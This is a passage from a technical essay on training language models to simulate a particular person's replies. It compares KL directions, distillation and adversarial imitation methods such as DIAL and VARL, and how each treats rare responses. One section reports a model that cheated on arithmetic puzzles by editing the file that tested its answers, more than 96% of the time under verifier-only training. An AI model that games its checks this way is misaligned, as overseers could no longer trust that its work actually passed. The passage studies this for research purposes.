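A student with little capacity might drop some of the teacher's less common responses, but these aren't necessarily the invented ones. In the broad simulator, the invented praise is twice as common as the real rejection, so such a student would probably lose the rejection first.

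The records also have to exclude her reply to the email in question. A teacher given that reply will put nearly all its probability on it, so the student will again be learning from single replies. Zucchet and Linderman found that giving a teacher information the student lacks makes the output less varied in general. The divergence settings that worked best in their experiments compensated for this.

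A teacher can also give weak guidance on text it would not have written. *LEAF-OPD* (Pang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a different task, teaching a model to withhold certain facts. Only the teacher had a prompt telling it to refuse. The student wrote answers, and the teacher scored each token given the text so far. The original teacher gave a low probability to the first tokens of a forbidden answer, but once those were in the text, it no longer gave low probabilities to the rest.

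With this weak teacher, a seven-billion-parameter Llama student trained with reverse KL still reproduced much of the forbidden text, with an overlap of 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 for forward KL. After light fine-tuning strengthened the teacher, the overlap was 0.003 for both objectives. The student also started from the fine-tuned teacher, so both the teacher and the student's starting point changed. Forward KL with the weak teacher still did worse than either objective with the strong teacher on a statistical test of forgetting and on general ability.

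The same weakness could affect a teacher that has a person's records. If the student opens with a stock compliment, the teacher may assign the highest probability to more stock praise, even if it would never have generated that opening itself.

To test how incidental habits pass from teacher to student, Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish and measured how often the student later answered in Spanish. Nearly all of the habit transferred, except when the student was trained by reverse KL on its own text. That student mostly kept to English, probably because the teacher still gave reasonable probability to English continuations of an English opening. This would be useful for keeping a teacher's quirks out of a simulator, but the student must also learn the person's style from the teacher, and the same mechanism could leave it with its old phrasing instead of the person's.

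### When mode-seeking appears

Textbooks illustrate mode-seeking by fitting a single bell curve to a target with several peaks. The plans from the previous section create the same situation, because one in twenty is flawed and a model that can't add must give every plan the same probability of rejection.

The best single distribution under forward KL is the ordinary average of her distributions over the plans. Under reverse KL it is their geometric average, rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose she rejects 99% of the flawed plans and 0.1% of the sound ones. The forward-KL model then rejects 5.0% of all plans, which is her overall rate. The reverse-KL model rejects 0.18%, or about one plan in 560, which shows that mode-seeking can occur with only two responses and doesn't require bell curves. If she never rejected a sound plan, the reverse-KL model would never reject any plan.

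A model that can add would reject the flawed plans and approve the sound ones under either objective. In 2024, Wu and colleagues argued mainly that the two objectives have the same optimum when the model can represent the target, and concluded that mode-seeking doesn't occur when one language model learns from another. At a single position, the softmax can represent any distribution over the vocabulary. The reverse-KL gradient is zero only if the ratio of the model's probability to the target's is the same for every token. Both distributions sum to 1, so that ratio must be 1 and the distributions must match. In their toy experiments, both directions matched the target after 200 to 250 passes, whatever its shape.

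The two objectives took different paths during training. Early on, forward KL fitted the common tokens better and reverse KL fitted the rare ones better. Reverse KL's advantage on rare tokens fits the gradient formula only where the student starts with too much probability on them, as it does with bland praise. Where the student starts with too little, as with the rejection, reverse KL is slower than forward KL. Real runs are much shorter, often 10 or 20 passes, so the path largely determines the result.

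The argument treats each position separately, but one set of parameters has to serve every context. Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, object that students are usually too small to match their teachers and that vocabularies are large. In their toy experiment with a 1,000-token vocabulary, forward and reverse KL performed similarly after 300 passes. With 50,000 tokens, reverse KL performed much better after the same number of passes because it had stopped fitting the tail.

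Zucchet and Linderman varied the difficulty directly in a toy model, where each context is a fixed random vector and a single matrix converts it to probabilities for 64 tokens. With few contexts, the matrix could fit them all, and students trained with either direction had almost the same entropy as the teacher. With more contexts, forward KL produced students that were more varied than the teacher, and reverse KL produced students that were less varied. When there were too many contexts or the teacher's distributions were too flat, reverse KL also produced students that were more varied than the teacher. They saw no such reversal, on average, in their experiments with real language models.

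For forward KL they prove an exact relation, which holds on the training data once training has converged:

average entropy of student = average entropy of teacher + average forward KL

In the example of the flawed plans, if the person's response to each plan is certain, her entropy is zero. The simulator that rejects 5% of plans at random has an entropy of 0.199 nats, which equals its forward KL. The relation also applies to SFT, where the "teacher" is the distribution behind the data, and implies that the model's entropy equals its training loss.

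A model with billions of parameters can easily store a thousand emails. A simulator of a person is more likely to fall short because it can't detect what that person detects. In those contexts, the textbook contrast applies, with forward KL spreading probability across the person's possible responses and reverse KL concentrating it on some of them.

### The case for reverse KL, and later tests

The best-known argument for reverse KL in language models came from MiniLLM, a distillation method that Gu and colleagues introduced in 2023. In Wu and colleagues' summary, forward KL makes a student learn too many long-tail variants of the teacher's output, and reverse KL avoids this. MiniLLM illustrated the argument with the single bell curve. The argument makes sense for an assistant, since one good answer is enough and a small model can concentrate on producing it, but a simulator that avoids the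 long-tail variants would lose some of the things the person says.

In their own comparison, Wu and colleagues found a small gap between forward and reverse KL, and neither always scored higher. They scored students by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. On one test set, a small GPT-2 student scored 23.5 with forward KL and 22.6 with reverse KL, while a small Llama student scored 22.2 with forward KL and 24.0 with reverse KL. They proposed a weighted mixture of the two, which scored best in their experiments. Luong and colleagues later ran a larger comparison, in which the mixture did worse than plain forward KL for two of three students.

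That comparison favored reverse KL on average, by a margin that shrank as the students got bigger:

| Student | Teacher | Forward KL (ROUGE-L) | Reverse KL (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 120 million parameters | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 16.66 | 19.34 |
| GPT-2, 340 million | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 19.55 | 20.51 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | OPT, 6.7 billion | 20.91 | 21.07 |

This fits the idea that reverse KL helps most when the student can't fit the teacher, although three students from two model families are weak evidence. Reverse KL also reduced the share of distinct word pairs in the output, from 0.755 with forward KL to 0.600, but a second measure of variety, based on the overlap between outputs, hardly differed. The students' average confidence was 0.75 with forward KL and 0.91 with reverse KL, which was higher than the teacher's.

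Luong and colleagues trace the overconfidence to the gradient. Under reverse KL, an error on any one response raises the probability of the others, including those that are already right. If a simulator approves plans 70% of the time, as the person does, but gives B, C and D 20%, 5% and 5%, its forward gradient for approval is zero. Its reverse gradient is −0.106, so training raises approvals above the person's rate. A flexible model corrects this once it has eliminated the praise, but a model that can't eliminate the praise ends up approving too often. Their proposed fix, which stops errors on the other tokens from pushing up the main one, recovered only a little of the lost variety, raising it from 0.601 to 0.622.

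An equal mixture of the two divergences isn't a safe compromise either, because the reverse KL gradient has no upper limit and can dominate the sum. Zucchet and Linderman also found that entropy at convergence dropped abruptly as they shifted the weight from forward to reverse KL.

By contrast, the largest controlled comparison among these studies favored forward KL on accuracy. Piskorz and colleagues tested each KL direction with each source of training text at two learning rates, using three random seeds per setting. Averaged over medical, scientific and arithmetic tasks, the one-billion-parameter students scored 71–73% with forward KL in every setting and between 35% and 72% with reverse KL. Reverse KL did best when the students wrote the training text themselves, which is consistent with its gradient mainly correcting what the student already produces. In a separate test on longer mathematical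 answers, reverse KL with student-written text scored highest at the lower learning rate, but each setting was run only once.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another matched comparison on mathematics, in which reverse KL raised average accuracy by 2.45 points. With responses of up to 4,096 tokens, reverse KL also produced low entropy and much longer answers. Some settings in the survey show no loss of coverage.

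The evidence on accuracy is mixed, and results depend on the student's size, the length of the answers and the tuning. The evidence on variety favors forward KL more consistently. None of these experiments measured how closely a student matched the frequencies of a person's responses, and in all of them the teacher's probabilities were available.

### Adding forward KL where the teacher is uncertain

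*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* combines forward and reverse KL token by token. The student generates its own solutions to mathematics problems, and training applies reverse KL at every position, adding forward KL where the entropy of the teacher's next-token distribution exceeds 0.8 nats. This is meant to make the student copy the teacher closely where only one continuation makes sense and keep the alternatives where several do.

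The motivation came from an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained with reverse KL alone. At 18.5% of the tokens the teacher wrote, its entropy was at least 1.0. For the student the figure was 6.8%. A toy experiment with 80 tokens suggested that reverse KL also gives an unstable signal at such points. When the target was sharply peaked, the student's most probable token changed about 7 times during training, and when the target was spread out, it changed about 84 times. (The toy student could sample only from its ten most probable tokens, which makes such instability more likely.)

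Compared with reverse KL alone, the combined method raised the share of problems that students solved at least once in eight attempts. Averaged over six problem sets, the gain was 1.4 percentage points for the smallest of three students, 2.4 for the middle one and 5.1 for the largest. On one set, the middle student's average accuracy was 67.2% with forward KL alone, 67.8% with reverse KL alone and 68.7% with the combination.

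The study also tested rewarding entropy directly. The student's variety stayed at about the same level, but it solved fewer problems on most of the tests and was further from the teacher at uncertain positions. As with the swapped rows in the previous section, a student can have the right amount of variety and still give the wrong responses.

The threshold is the weak point for a simulator. If the teacher matched the person in the worked example exactly, its entropy at the choice between the four replies would be 0.753 nats, below the threshold of 0.8, so training would add no forward KL there. A choice that goes one way 95% of the time and the other way 5% has an entropy of only 0.199 nats. Rare responses usually occur as alternatives to a very common one, which keeps the entropy low, so an entropy rule mainly adds forward KL at choices that are fairly even. A lower threshold would include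 more of the choices with rare responses.

The method also computes forward KL over only the teacher's 16 most probable tokens, to save memory and to avoid training the student on the long tail of unlikely tokens. Many distillation methods truncate in a similar way, and Zucchet and Linderman show that the effect on variety depends on how the method handles the remaining probability. If it rescales the retained probabilities to sum to 1, every other token has a target of zero. A rejection with a 5% probability would usually be retained if it begins with a common word, but an unusual turn of phrase might not be.

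### A test with personas

*Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares forward and reverse KL in a setting closer to a specific person. The researchers trained small add-ons to a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each giving the assistant one manner (warm, impersonal, concise or thorough). The teacher was the same model, prompted with a description of the manner and a critique of the student's draft. A separate classifier chose which add-ons to use for each request.

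They trained one version with forward KL and one with reverse KL, and had both answer the same 499 requests. A language model judged which answer better fitted the preference stated in the request. It picked the forward KL answer in 201 cases and the reverse KL answer in 149, with 149 ties. Counting each tie as half a win, forward KL won 55% of the time, with a 95% interval of 52% to 59%.

The average combines results that differ widely by manner. Forward KL won 68% of comparisons when the request called for an impersonal answer, 69% when it called for an impersonal and thorough one, and 40% when it called only for concision. The forward-KL version kept more probability on hedging words, and the reverse-KL version had lower entropy, closer to the teacher's.

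Shen and colleagues ran each objective once, and the interval accounts only for variation in the choice of requests, so a second pair of runs could give a different result. They had also used forward KL when tuning the rules for combining add-ons, which may have favored it. The experiment tested assistants fitted to what a user prefers to receive. The judge did not compare answers with what a particular person would have written, so an assistant could win while omitting or inventing responses that would matter in a simulator of that person.

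## Adversarial imitation

Adversarial imitation makes up for the missing probabilities with a discriminator, a second model that learns to distinguish the person's recorded replies from simulated ones. Much of the theory comes from robotics, where a controller learns from an expert's demonstrations. Researchers there disagree about why the method works.

### The training loop

In each round, the simulator writes replies to a batch of emails. The discriminator then trains to distinguish these from an equal number of the person's recorded replies. For each reply y, it outputs D(y), the estimated probability that the person wrote it. A formula converts D into a reward, and reinforcement learning makes simulated replies with above-average rewards more probable and the rest less probable. In the next round, the simulator writes new replies, and the discriminator must learn to detect any remaining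 differences.

The discriminator's training maximises the average log-probability of the correct label. The part of that average that depends on a given reply is proportional to

p(y|x) · log D(y) + q(y|x) · log(1 − D(y))

Its derivative with respect to D is p/D − q/(1−D), which is zero when

D(y) = p(y|x) / [ p(y|x) + q(y|x) ]

This is the best possible discriminator. Its output is ½ for a reply that the simulator gives exactly as often as the person does, close to 1 for a reply that the simulator omits, and close to 0 for an invention. Since 1 − D is q/(p+q), dividing one by the other leaves D/(1−D) = p/q, and so

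log D − log(1−D) = log(p/q)

If the reward is log D − log(1−D), its average over the simulator's replies is therefore −KL(q‖p), so maximising it minimises reverse KL. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, use this argument to show that adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a method from robotics, minimises reverse KL. The reward depends on q, but the update treats it as fixed. For this reward, doing so does not change the gradient, because the omitted term is a sum of changes in probability, which is always zero.

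### Other rewards and other divergences

An older method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With m as the equal mixture (p+q)/2, this is

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric in p and q and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.693 nats. In the worked example it is 0.034 for the broad simulator and 0.016 for the narrow one. The narrow simulator does better here mainly because it omits about 5% of replies, while the broad one invents about 10%.

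Two different rewards go by the name of GAIL. Ghasemipour and colleagues give it as log D, while the version in Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, amounts to −log(1−D). With the best possible discriminator, only −log(1−D) follows the slope of the Jensen–Shannon divergence exactly. The choice matters for rare responses, as the rewards in the worked example show:

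| Reward | Narrow simulator: rejection | Narrow simulator: approval | Broad simulator: praise | Broad simulator: approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log D − log(1−D) | 3.91 | −0.06 | −4.61 | 0.12 |
| log D | −0.02 | −0.72 | −4.62 | −0.63 |
| −log(1−D) | 3.93 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.53 |

Only differences between rewards affect training. With log D, the reward for praise is about 4 lower than for approval, but the reward for a rejection is only 0.7 higher, so training removes inventions much more strongly than it restores omissions. With −log(1−D), training restores omissions much more strongly than it removes inventions. With AIRL's reward, both differences are large. The last row uses D itself as the reward, as in a 2026 method described below.

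### How a lost rejection could come back

When the narrow simulator writes one of its rare rejections, AIRL's reward of 3.91 raises the probability of rejections. As rejections become more common, they become weaker evidence that the person wrote the text, so the reward from an updated discriminator falls. It is 0.92 when the simulator rejects 2% of plans and zero when it rejects 5%, as the person does. If the simulator overshot to 20%, the reward would be −1.39. In principle, the simulator's rejection rate therefore settles at the person's rate.

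This correction depends on updating the discriminator. If the developer froze it after the first round, every rejection would keep receiving a reward of 3.91, and a simulator that rejected every plan would have the highest average reward. Wang and colleagues' Turing rewards come from a fixed judge, so they lack this correction.

Training can reward a rejection only after the simulator writes one, so the vanishing gradient of reverse KL also occurs here. Many methods sample several replies to the same email and compare their rewards. In a group of eight replies, the narrow simulator writes at least one rejection 0.8% of the time, compared with 15% for a simulator that already rejects 2% of plans. Adversarial training is thus better suited to correcting a rate that SFT has left too low than to restoring a response that has almost disappeared.

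The discriminator also learns from the mailbox used for SFT. If the mailbox contains no rejections, every rejection in the discriminator's training data is labeled "simulated", and the discriminator will learn that rejections are a sign of the simulator. Rejections then receive negative reward, and training removes the few that the simulator still produces.

Even when the mailbox contains rejections, they help the discriminator little. Against the narrow simulator, its best strategy for classifying a single reply is to label rejections and praise as the person's and everything else as simulated, which is right 52.5% of the time. A difference in length or sign-off that appears in every reply would help it far more, so it will probably learn that first.

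The discriminator may also be unable to tell whether a rejection is justified. In the earlier example, the person rejects only plans whose figures don't add up. A discriminator that can't add couldn't distinguish that person from a simulator that rejected 5% of plans at random.

### The disagreement in robot imitation

Ke and colleagues argue that imitators should use reverse KL. Their example is a racing driver who sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. Behaviour cloning, the robotics term for supervised learning on an expert's actions, fits a single bell curve to the steering angle, so it averages the two routes and drives into the obstacle. They found that GAIL can fail in the same way.

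Their simplest test has three actions. The expert takes each of the first two half the time and never takes the third. The learner must choose between two pure policies, one that always takes the first action and one that always takes the second, and a mixed policy that takes all three. Each pure policy has infinite forward KL because it never takes one of the expert's actions, so minimizing forward KL selects the mixed policy. The mixed policy has infinite reverse KL because it sometimes takes the third action, so minimizing reverse KL selects a pure policy. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is finite for all three policies, and it is lower for the mixed policy as long as that policy takes the third action less than half the time. If the third action were a crash, a policy that crashed 49% of the time would score better than one that never crashed.

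Ke and colleagues then computed exact divergences for every policy on a three-by-three grid with an undesirable square in the middle. Minimizing reverse KL again produced a policy that followed one of the expert's routes, while minimizing either of the other two divergences produced a policy that blended the routes.

The case for reverse KL rests on the stated premise that, for many tasks, reproducing one of the expert's ways of acting is enough. A robot needs only one way around an obstacle, but a simulator that always approves has failed to reproduce a person who sometimes rejects. The danger of blending is also smaller in text. A language model that gives 95% probability to the first word of an approval and 5% to the first word of a rejection will write one or the other, not something halfway between. Blending is mainly a risk where the model can't distinguish one context from another.

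Ke and colleagues prefer reverse KL, but they also note that the ratio its discriminator must estimate has no upper limit, so a good estimate may require exponentially many samples. And no finite set of demonstrations can establish which actions the expert would never take. For a simulator of a person, the discriminator therefore can't reliably tell whether a reply missing from the mailbox is one the person would never write or just a rare one.

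Ghasemipour and colleagues asked why adversarial methods perform so much better than behaviour cloning when they have only a few demonstrations. One hypothesis is that adversarial methods also match the expert's states, the situations the expert gets into, whereas behaviour cloning matches only the expert's actions in those states. A cloned controller that makes a small mistake can end up in a situation the demonstrations never covered. The other hypothesis is that mode-seeking helps, because a learner with little data does better by perfecting one way of acting than by trying to cover several.

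"A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods" tests whether AIRL outperforms behaviour cloning because it minimises reverse KL or because it matches the states the expert visits. The paper introduces FAIRL, an adversarial method meant to minimise forward KL, and compares the methods on four simulated robots with 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations and three random seeds each. With four demonstrations, the Ant robot scored 82 with behaviour cloning, 6,024 with AIRL and 6,607 with FAIRL, and behaviour cloning was also far behind on the other robots. Since FAIRL did about as well as AIRL, the paper concludes that matching states explains most of the advantage. DAgger, which asks the expert what to do in situations the learner reaches, achieved similar scores with 32 demonstrations, which supports the same conclusion.

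The results leave the mode-seeking hypothesis open, and Ghasemipour and colleagues say that testing it would require experts who act in several distinct ways. Ke and colleagues' larger experiments don't settle it either, because their simulated experts also had only one way of moving. Both of their methods got stuck until the researchers added some of the task's true reward to the training signal. Reverse KL then did better than GAIL on three robots and about as well on three others.

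FAIRL may also not be a clean test of forward KL. Its reward is (p/q) · log(q/p), which averages to −KL(p‖q) over the simulator's own replies. But an update that treats the reward as fixed follows forward KL only if the reward is p/q. For a rejection by the narrow simulator, p/q is 50, while FAIRL's reward is −196, so a FAIRL update would make rejections even rarer. Ghasemipour and colleagues noticed this severe penalty on behavior that is more common in the expert than in the learner, and they interpret it as making the learner cover the expert's distribution from the outside inwards. Their finding that two very different rewards both beat cloning still stands, but FAIRL's reward would be a poor choice for recovering rare responses.

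Matching states should matter most when the simulator holds long conversations, because each message it writes becomes part of the context for the next. When it answers a single email, the context comes from the colleague, so the simulator can drift only within its own reply.

### DIAL: simulated users of a mental health chatbot

In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) apply adversarial imitation to conversations. Their company, Slingshot AI, makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, and they wanted simulated users realistic enough to reveal its failures. They first fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on real sessions. When they used 10,000 sessions, 75.6% of the word pairs in an average simulated session were distinct. This rose to 78.2% with 40,000 sessions and fell to 72.8% with 160,000. For real users, the figure was 87.2%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the fall to the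 model learning common patterns at the expense of rare ones.

They then ran three rounds of adversarial training on the 160,000-session model. In each round, a smaller Llama model, the discriminator, learned to classify sessions as real or simulated and updated its estimate after every user message. The reward for a message is the change it causes in the log-odds that the session is real. If the discriminator is perfect and the chatbot behaves the same way in real and simulated sessions, this reward equals log(p/q) for that message given the conversation so far, which is AIRL's reward.

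DIAL instead uses the reward to build preference pairs. It takes the messages with the lowest rewards, samples eight alternatives for each, and pairs the best alternative with a worse one. It keeps a pair only if the better message's reward is positive and the worse one's is negative. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the simulator to raise the probability of the better message relative to the worse one. Because the pairs stay fixed within a round, the simulator has less opportunity to exploit the discriminator's mistakes than if it kept generating new messages for the same discriminator to score.

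| Measure | SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word pairs per session (real users: 0.872) | 0.728 | 0.839 | 0.821 | 0.841 |
| Discriminator's score after the first message | 24.3 | 5.5 | 8.2 | 5.5 |
| Discriminator's score after the tenth message | 80.1 | 58.3 | 51.3 | 33.9 |
| Human judges' accuracy | 67% | 64% | 56% | 55% |

The discriminator's score is the correlation between its labels and the truth, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A new discriminator was trained on each simulator's output. By the third round, the discriminator was close to guessing after one message but still clearly better than guessing after ten. The human judges were team members who had used the simulators before. For each simulator, they tried to pick the real session out of each of 100 pairs, so a drop in accuracy from 67% to 55% could be due to chance.

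The simulated users also became more useful for testing. Zhu and colleagues compared the kinds of failure that 14 chatbots showed with simulated and with real users. The KL divergence between the two distributions of failures fell from 0.671 after SFT to 0.148 after the third round. On MultiWOZ, a public dataset of conversations about tasks such as booking hotels, the simulated users' share of distinct word pairs fell slightly in the first round, from 0.106 to 0.101. It then rose to 0.211 by the third round, compared with 0.229 for people.

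### Whether lexical diversity shows coverage of rare responses

DIAL's diversity figures come from counting word pairs within each session and averaging over many users' sessions. They show that simulated users repeated themselves less, but a simulator could vary the wording of its approvals and still never reject a plan.

In the same study, GPT-4o, which was prompted but not fine-tuned, reached 0.837 distinct word pairs per session, practically the same as DIAL's third round. But the users it simulated were unrealistically compliant and almost never became aggressive towards the chatbot. Its messages scored 0.128 on MAUVE, which measures how closely two collections of text match on a scale from 0 to 1, while those of DIAL's third round scored 0.974.

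The most relevant measure is how often users take particular kinds of action, such as disagreeing with the chatbot. SFT had already brought these rates close to those of real users, and adversarial training barely reduced the distance, from 0.1388 to 0.1382. The distance is a cross-entropy, which wouldn't reach zero even for a perfect simulator, so this small drop could be a larger share of the remaining possible improvement than it appears. The rates also pool all users, so a simulator could match them by having every user disagree occasionally when in reality a few users disagree all the time.

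The simulator's prompt also contained information that a simulator of a person would not usually have. It included the user's profile, earlier sessions, and a summary of the session being simulated, which could reveal whether the user had resisted the chatbot's advice that day. Zhu and colleagues simulated each context only twice, which is far too few times to estimate the frequency of a response that occurs 5% of the time.

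Near-chance discriminator accuracy isn't strong evidence of coverage either. The narrow simulator omitted nearly all of the person's rejections, yet even the best possible discriminator would be right only 52.5% of the time on single replies. The omission is easier to detect across several replies. Given ten replies to different plans, a discriminator that labels the set "person" if it contains a rejection and "simulator" otherwise would be right about 70% of the time. A discriminator for a simulated individual should therefore classify several replies together.

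### Combining a discriminator with a verifier

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use a discriminator to keep a model's output similar to its demonstrations while reinforcement learning improves its accuracy. Their method, VARL, applies to tasks where a verifier, which can be a program or a judge, checks whether an answer succeeds. The reward is the discriminator's score, D, if the answer passes and zero if it fails. They use D itself because it stays between 0 and 1, which makes training more stable than an unbounded log ratio would. However, this also gives the model less incentive to restore responses it omits. The reward for a rejection by the narrow simulator is only about twice the reward for an approval, however rare rejections become.

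In the first of three tasks, the model had to fix faulty programs. Training with VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, and the fixes stayed about as small as those of human programmers. Training with the verifier alone reached similar accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite whole programs. In the second task, the model wrote stories and a language model compared them with human ones. VARL's stories won 22% of the comparisons, up from 2% before training. Stories from the model trained with the judge alone won slightly more often, but over half of them had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

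No verifier exists for what a person would say, so the discriminator-only version is the relevant comparison for a simulator. On stories, it kept the mix of styles close to the human mix, while SFT moved the mix further from it. The human stories came from many writers, so this result again shows coverage of many people's styles rather than one person's.

The third task is a rare case where the frequency of an uncommon behaviour in the demonstrations is known. The model had to solve arithmetic puzzles, but it could cheat by editing the file that tested its answer. Another model wrote the demonstrations and cheated in 10% of them. After VARL training, the model cheated about 1% of the time. Models trained by SFT and then with the verifier alone cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty.

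The trained model cheats a tenth as often as its demonstrators did. Damani and colleagues count this as a success because cheating is unwanted, but it means the model fails to imitate part of the demonstrators' behavior. Cheating passed the verifier, so that part of the reward did not discourage it. During training, cheating rose briefly and then fell to nearly zero, and Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator had learned to use it to identify the model's outputs. A person's rare rejections could disappear in the same way if the simulator temporarily overproduced them.

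One of VARL's safeguards may have contributed. Adversarial training can cycle, with the simulator dropping a behaviour when the discriminator detects it and returning to it when the discriminator no longer does. To prevent this, half of the simulated examples used to train VARL's discriminator are sampled at random from the model's whole history. The discriminator then compares the demonstrations with a mixture of past and present models, so a behaviour that the model once overused can keep a low score even after it has become too rare.

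Damani and colleagues also found that a discriminator given whole stories relied on their length, and the model's stories swung between long and short. Training became more stable when the discriminator was given short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead. A developer simulating a person could similarly give the discriminator only the decision in each reply, such as whether she approved the plan, asked for data or rejected it. Rejections would then be much harder to miss, but the simulator would have to learn her wording another way.

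## Reward fine-tuning with similarity, likelihood and human-likeness scores

The discriminator in adversarial imitation keeps learning, so a reply gets no extra reward once the simulator gives it as often as the person does. Most reward fine-tuning of simulators uses the same kind of reinforcement learning but with a fixed scoring function. The score can measure similarity to the recorded reply, the probability the model assigns to that reply, how human the generated reply looks to a judge, or how well it matches a written profile. The choice of score largely determines what happens to rare responses.

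### Why a fixed score favors a single response

If R(y) is the score of reply y, training maximises the average score

Σ_y q(y|x) · R(y)

The average score can't exceed the highest score, so a simulator maximizes its average by always giving the highest-scoring reply. If several replies tie for the highest score, any mixture of them does equally well. How often the person gives each reply affects the result only through the scores.

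Suppose the score is the similarity between the simulated reply and the one the person actually sent. It is 1 if both are of the same kind, 0.5 if one is an approval and the other a request for more data, and 0 otherwise. The simulator doesn't know which reply she sent, so what counts is the average over her possible replies:

- Approving every time earns 0.70 · 1 + 0.249 · 0.5 = 0.82.
- Asking for data every time earns 0.249 · 1 + 0.70 · 0.5 = 0.60.
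- Rejecting every time earns 0.05.
- Praising every time earns 0.001.

The simulator maximizes its average score by approving every plan. One that matched the person's distribution exactly would score only 0.73, because two independent replies from the same person often differ. Training would therefore make a perfect simulator worse by pushing it toward approval. The gradient of the average score with respect to a reply's logit is q(v) · (R(v) − average score), which for the perfect simulator is +0.067 for approval and −0.034 for rejection. The problem remains without partial credit. If only exact matches counted, constant approval would score 0.70 and the perfect simulator 0.55.

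This collapse happens separately within each context the model can distinguish. In the earlier case, the person rejects 99% of plans whose figures don't add up and 0.1% of the others. A model that can add gets the highest reward by rejecting every flawed plan and no sound one, which is very close to what she does. A model that can't add gets the highest reward by approving everything, whereas maximum likelihood would train it to reject 5% of plans at random. A similarity reward can therefore teach a rare response if the model can detect its cause, but otherwise removes it.

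### Drift among equally good responses

A developer might try to protect rare responses with a more generous score that gives full marks to anything the person could plausibly say. Every mixture of those replies would then have the same average score. But Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that ordinary training still drives the replies apart. For a softmax model that follows the exact gradient in small steps, the ratio between any two replies i and j changes at the rate

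d/dt log [ q(i) / q(j) ] = q(i) · a(i) − q(j) · a(j)

where a(i) is the reply's advantage, its score minus the current average. If two replies have the same positive advantage, the more common one gains faster, and its lead grows.

The effect is large in the worked example, where training starts from the broad simulator and the score is 0 for bland praise and 1 for every other reply. When training has cut praise from 10% to the person's own rate of 0.1%, approvals have risen from 62% to 94%, requests for data have fallen from 23% to 5.4%, and rejections have fallen from 5% to 0.8%. Rejections fell even though they scored the same as approvals, because approvals took most of the probability that praise lost and also took probability from the other replies.

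Sinha and colleagues describe this collapse as independent of the optimisation algorithm, a broader claim than their theorem supports. The factor q(i) comes from plain gradient ascent on the logits. A natural-gradient method, which rescales the update to cancel that factor, would keep equally scored replies in their original proportions. If all replies had exactly the same score, the advantages would be zero and the exact gradient would also leave the proportions unchanged, although chance differences between batches could still make them drift.

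Their remedy is to divide each reply's score by its probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the scores. They tested it on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares several samples for the same prompt, ended up in one region even with an exploration bonus, while the corrected version recovered all four.

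A simulator should give each reply as often as she does, so the correction helps only if the scores are proportional to her frequencies. Scores that credit only exact matches meet this condition, because a reply's average score is then the probability that she gives it. If approvals and requests for data earn half credit for each other, the corrected simulator would ask for data 41% of the time instead of 25%. The method also estimates each reply's probability from a small group of samples. In a group of eight, a rejection that appears once is given a probability of one in eight, whether its true probability is 5% or 0.1%, so the correction is too weak for rare responses, which need it most.

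### Likelihood as a reward

Reinforcement learning can avoid converging on a single response. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) uses as its reward the log-probability that the model gives to the recorded reply. Averaged over the person's replies, this reward is the negative of the cross-entropy loss, so maximising it minimises forward KL. Because q appears inside a logarithm, the total is not a plain average of fixed scores, and its maximum is at q = p. Statisticians call such a reward a proper scoring rule, since a forecaster scores highest on average by stating the true probabilities.

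The two rewards rank the simulators in the worked example very differently:

| Simulator | Average similarity | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 0.729 | −0.753 |
| Broad | 0.652 | −0.853 |
| Narrow | 0.765 | −0.901 |
| Always approves | 0.825 | −∞ |

Similarity ranks constant approval best, while log-probability ranks it last.

The result depends on whether the reward scores the simulator's replies or the person's. Suppose a developer had a fixed model of the person and rewarded each simulated reply with its log-probability under that model. Approval would score −0.36 and rejection −3.00, so the simulator would again maximize its reward by approving every time. To reproduce the person's actual frequencies, the developer would need to score the probabilities that the simulator assigns to replies the person wrote.

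When the model answers directly, this reward gives ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning adds nothing. It becomes useful when the model writes out some reasoning z before it replies. The probability of the recorded reply is then an average over all the reasoning the model might have written, which is impractical to compute. Gandhi and colleagues instead maximise a lower bound:

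log q(y|x) = log E_z[ q(y|x, z) ] ≥ E_z[ log q(y|x, z) ]

The gradient of the bound has two parts. The first is SFT on the recorded reply, given a sampled piece of reasoning. The second is reinforcement learning on the reasoning, which raises the probability of samples that made the recorded reply more likely than other samples did.

The bound penalizes rare responses more than the true log-probability does. Suppose the person rejects 5% of plans for no visible reason. The model could reproduce this with reasoning that always leaves a 5% chance of rejection, which scores −0.199 on the bound. It could also reason to a firm conclusion each time, approval in 95% of cases and rejection in 5%, and follow through 99% of the time. It would then reject 5.9% of plans, and its true log-probability would still be about −0.199, but it would score −0.447 on the bound. If it always concluded in favor of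 approval, with the same follow-through, it would score better on the bound, at −0.240.

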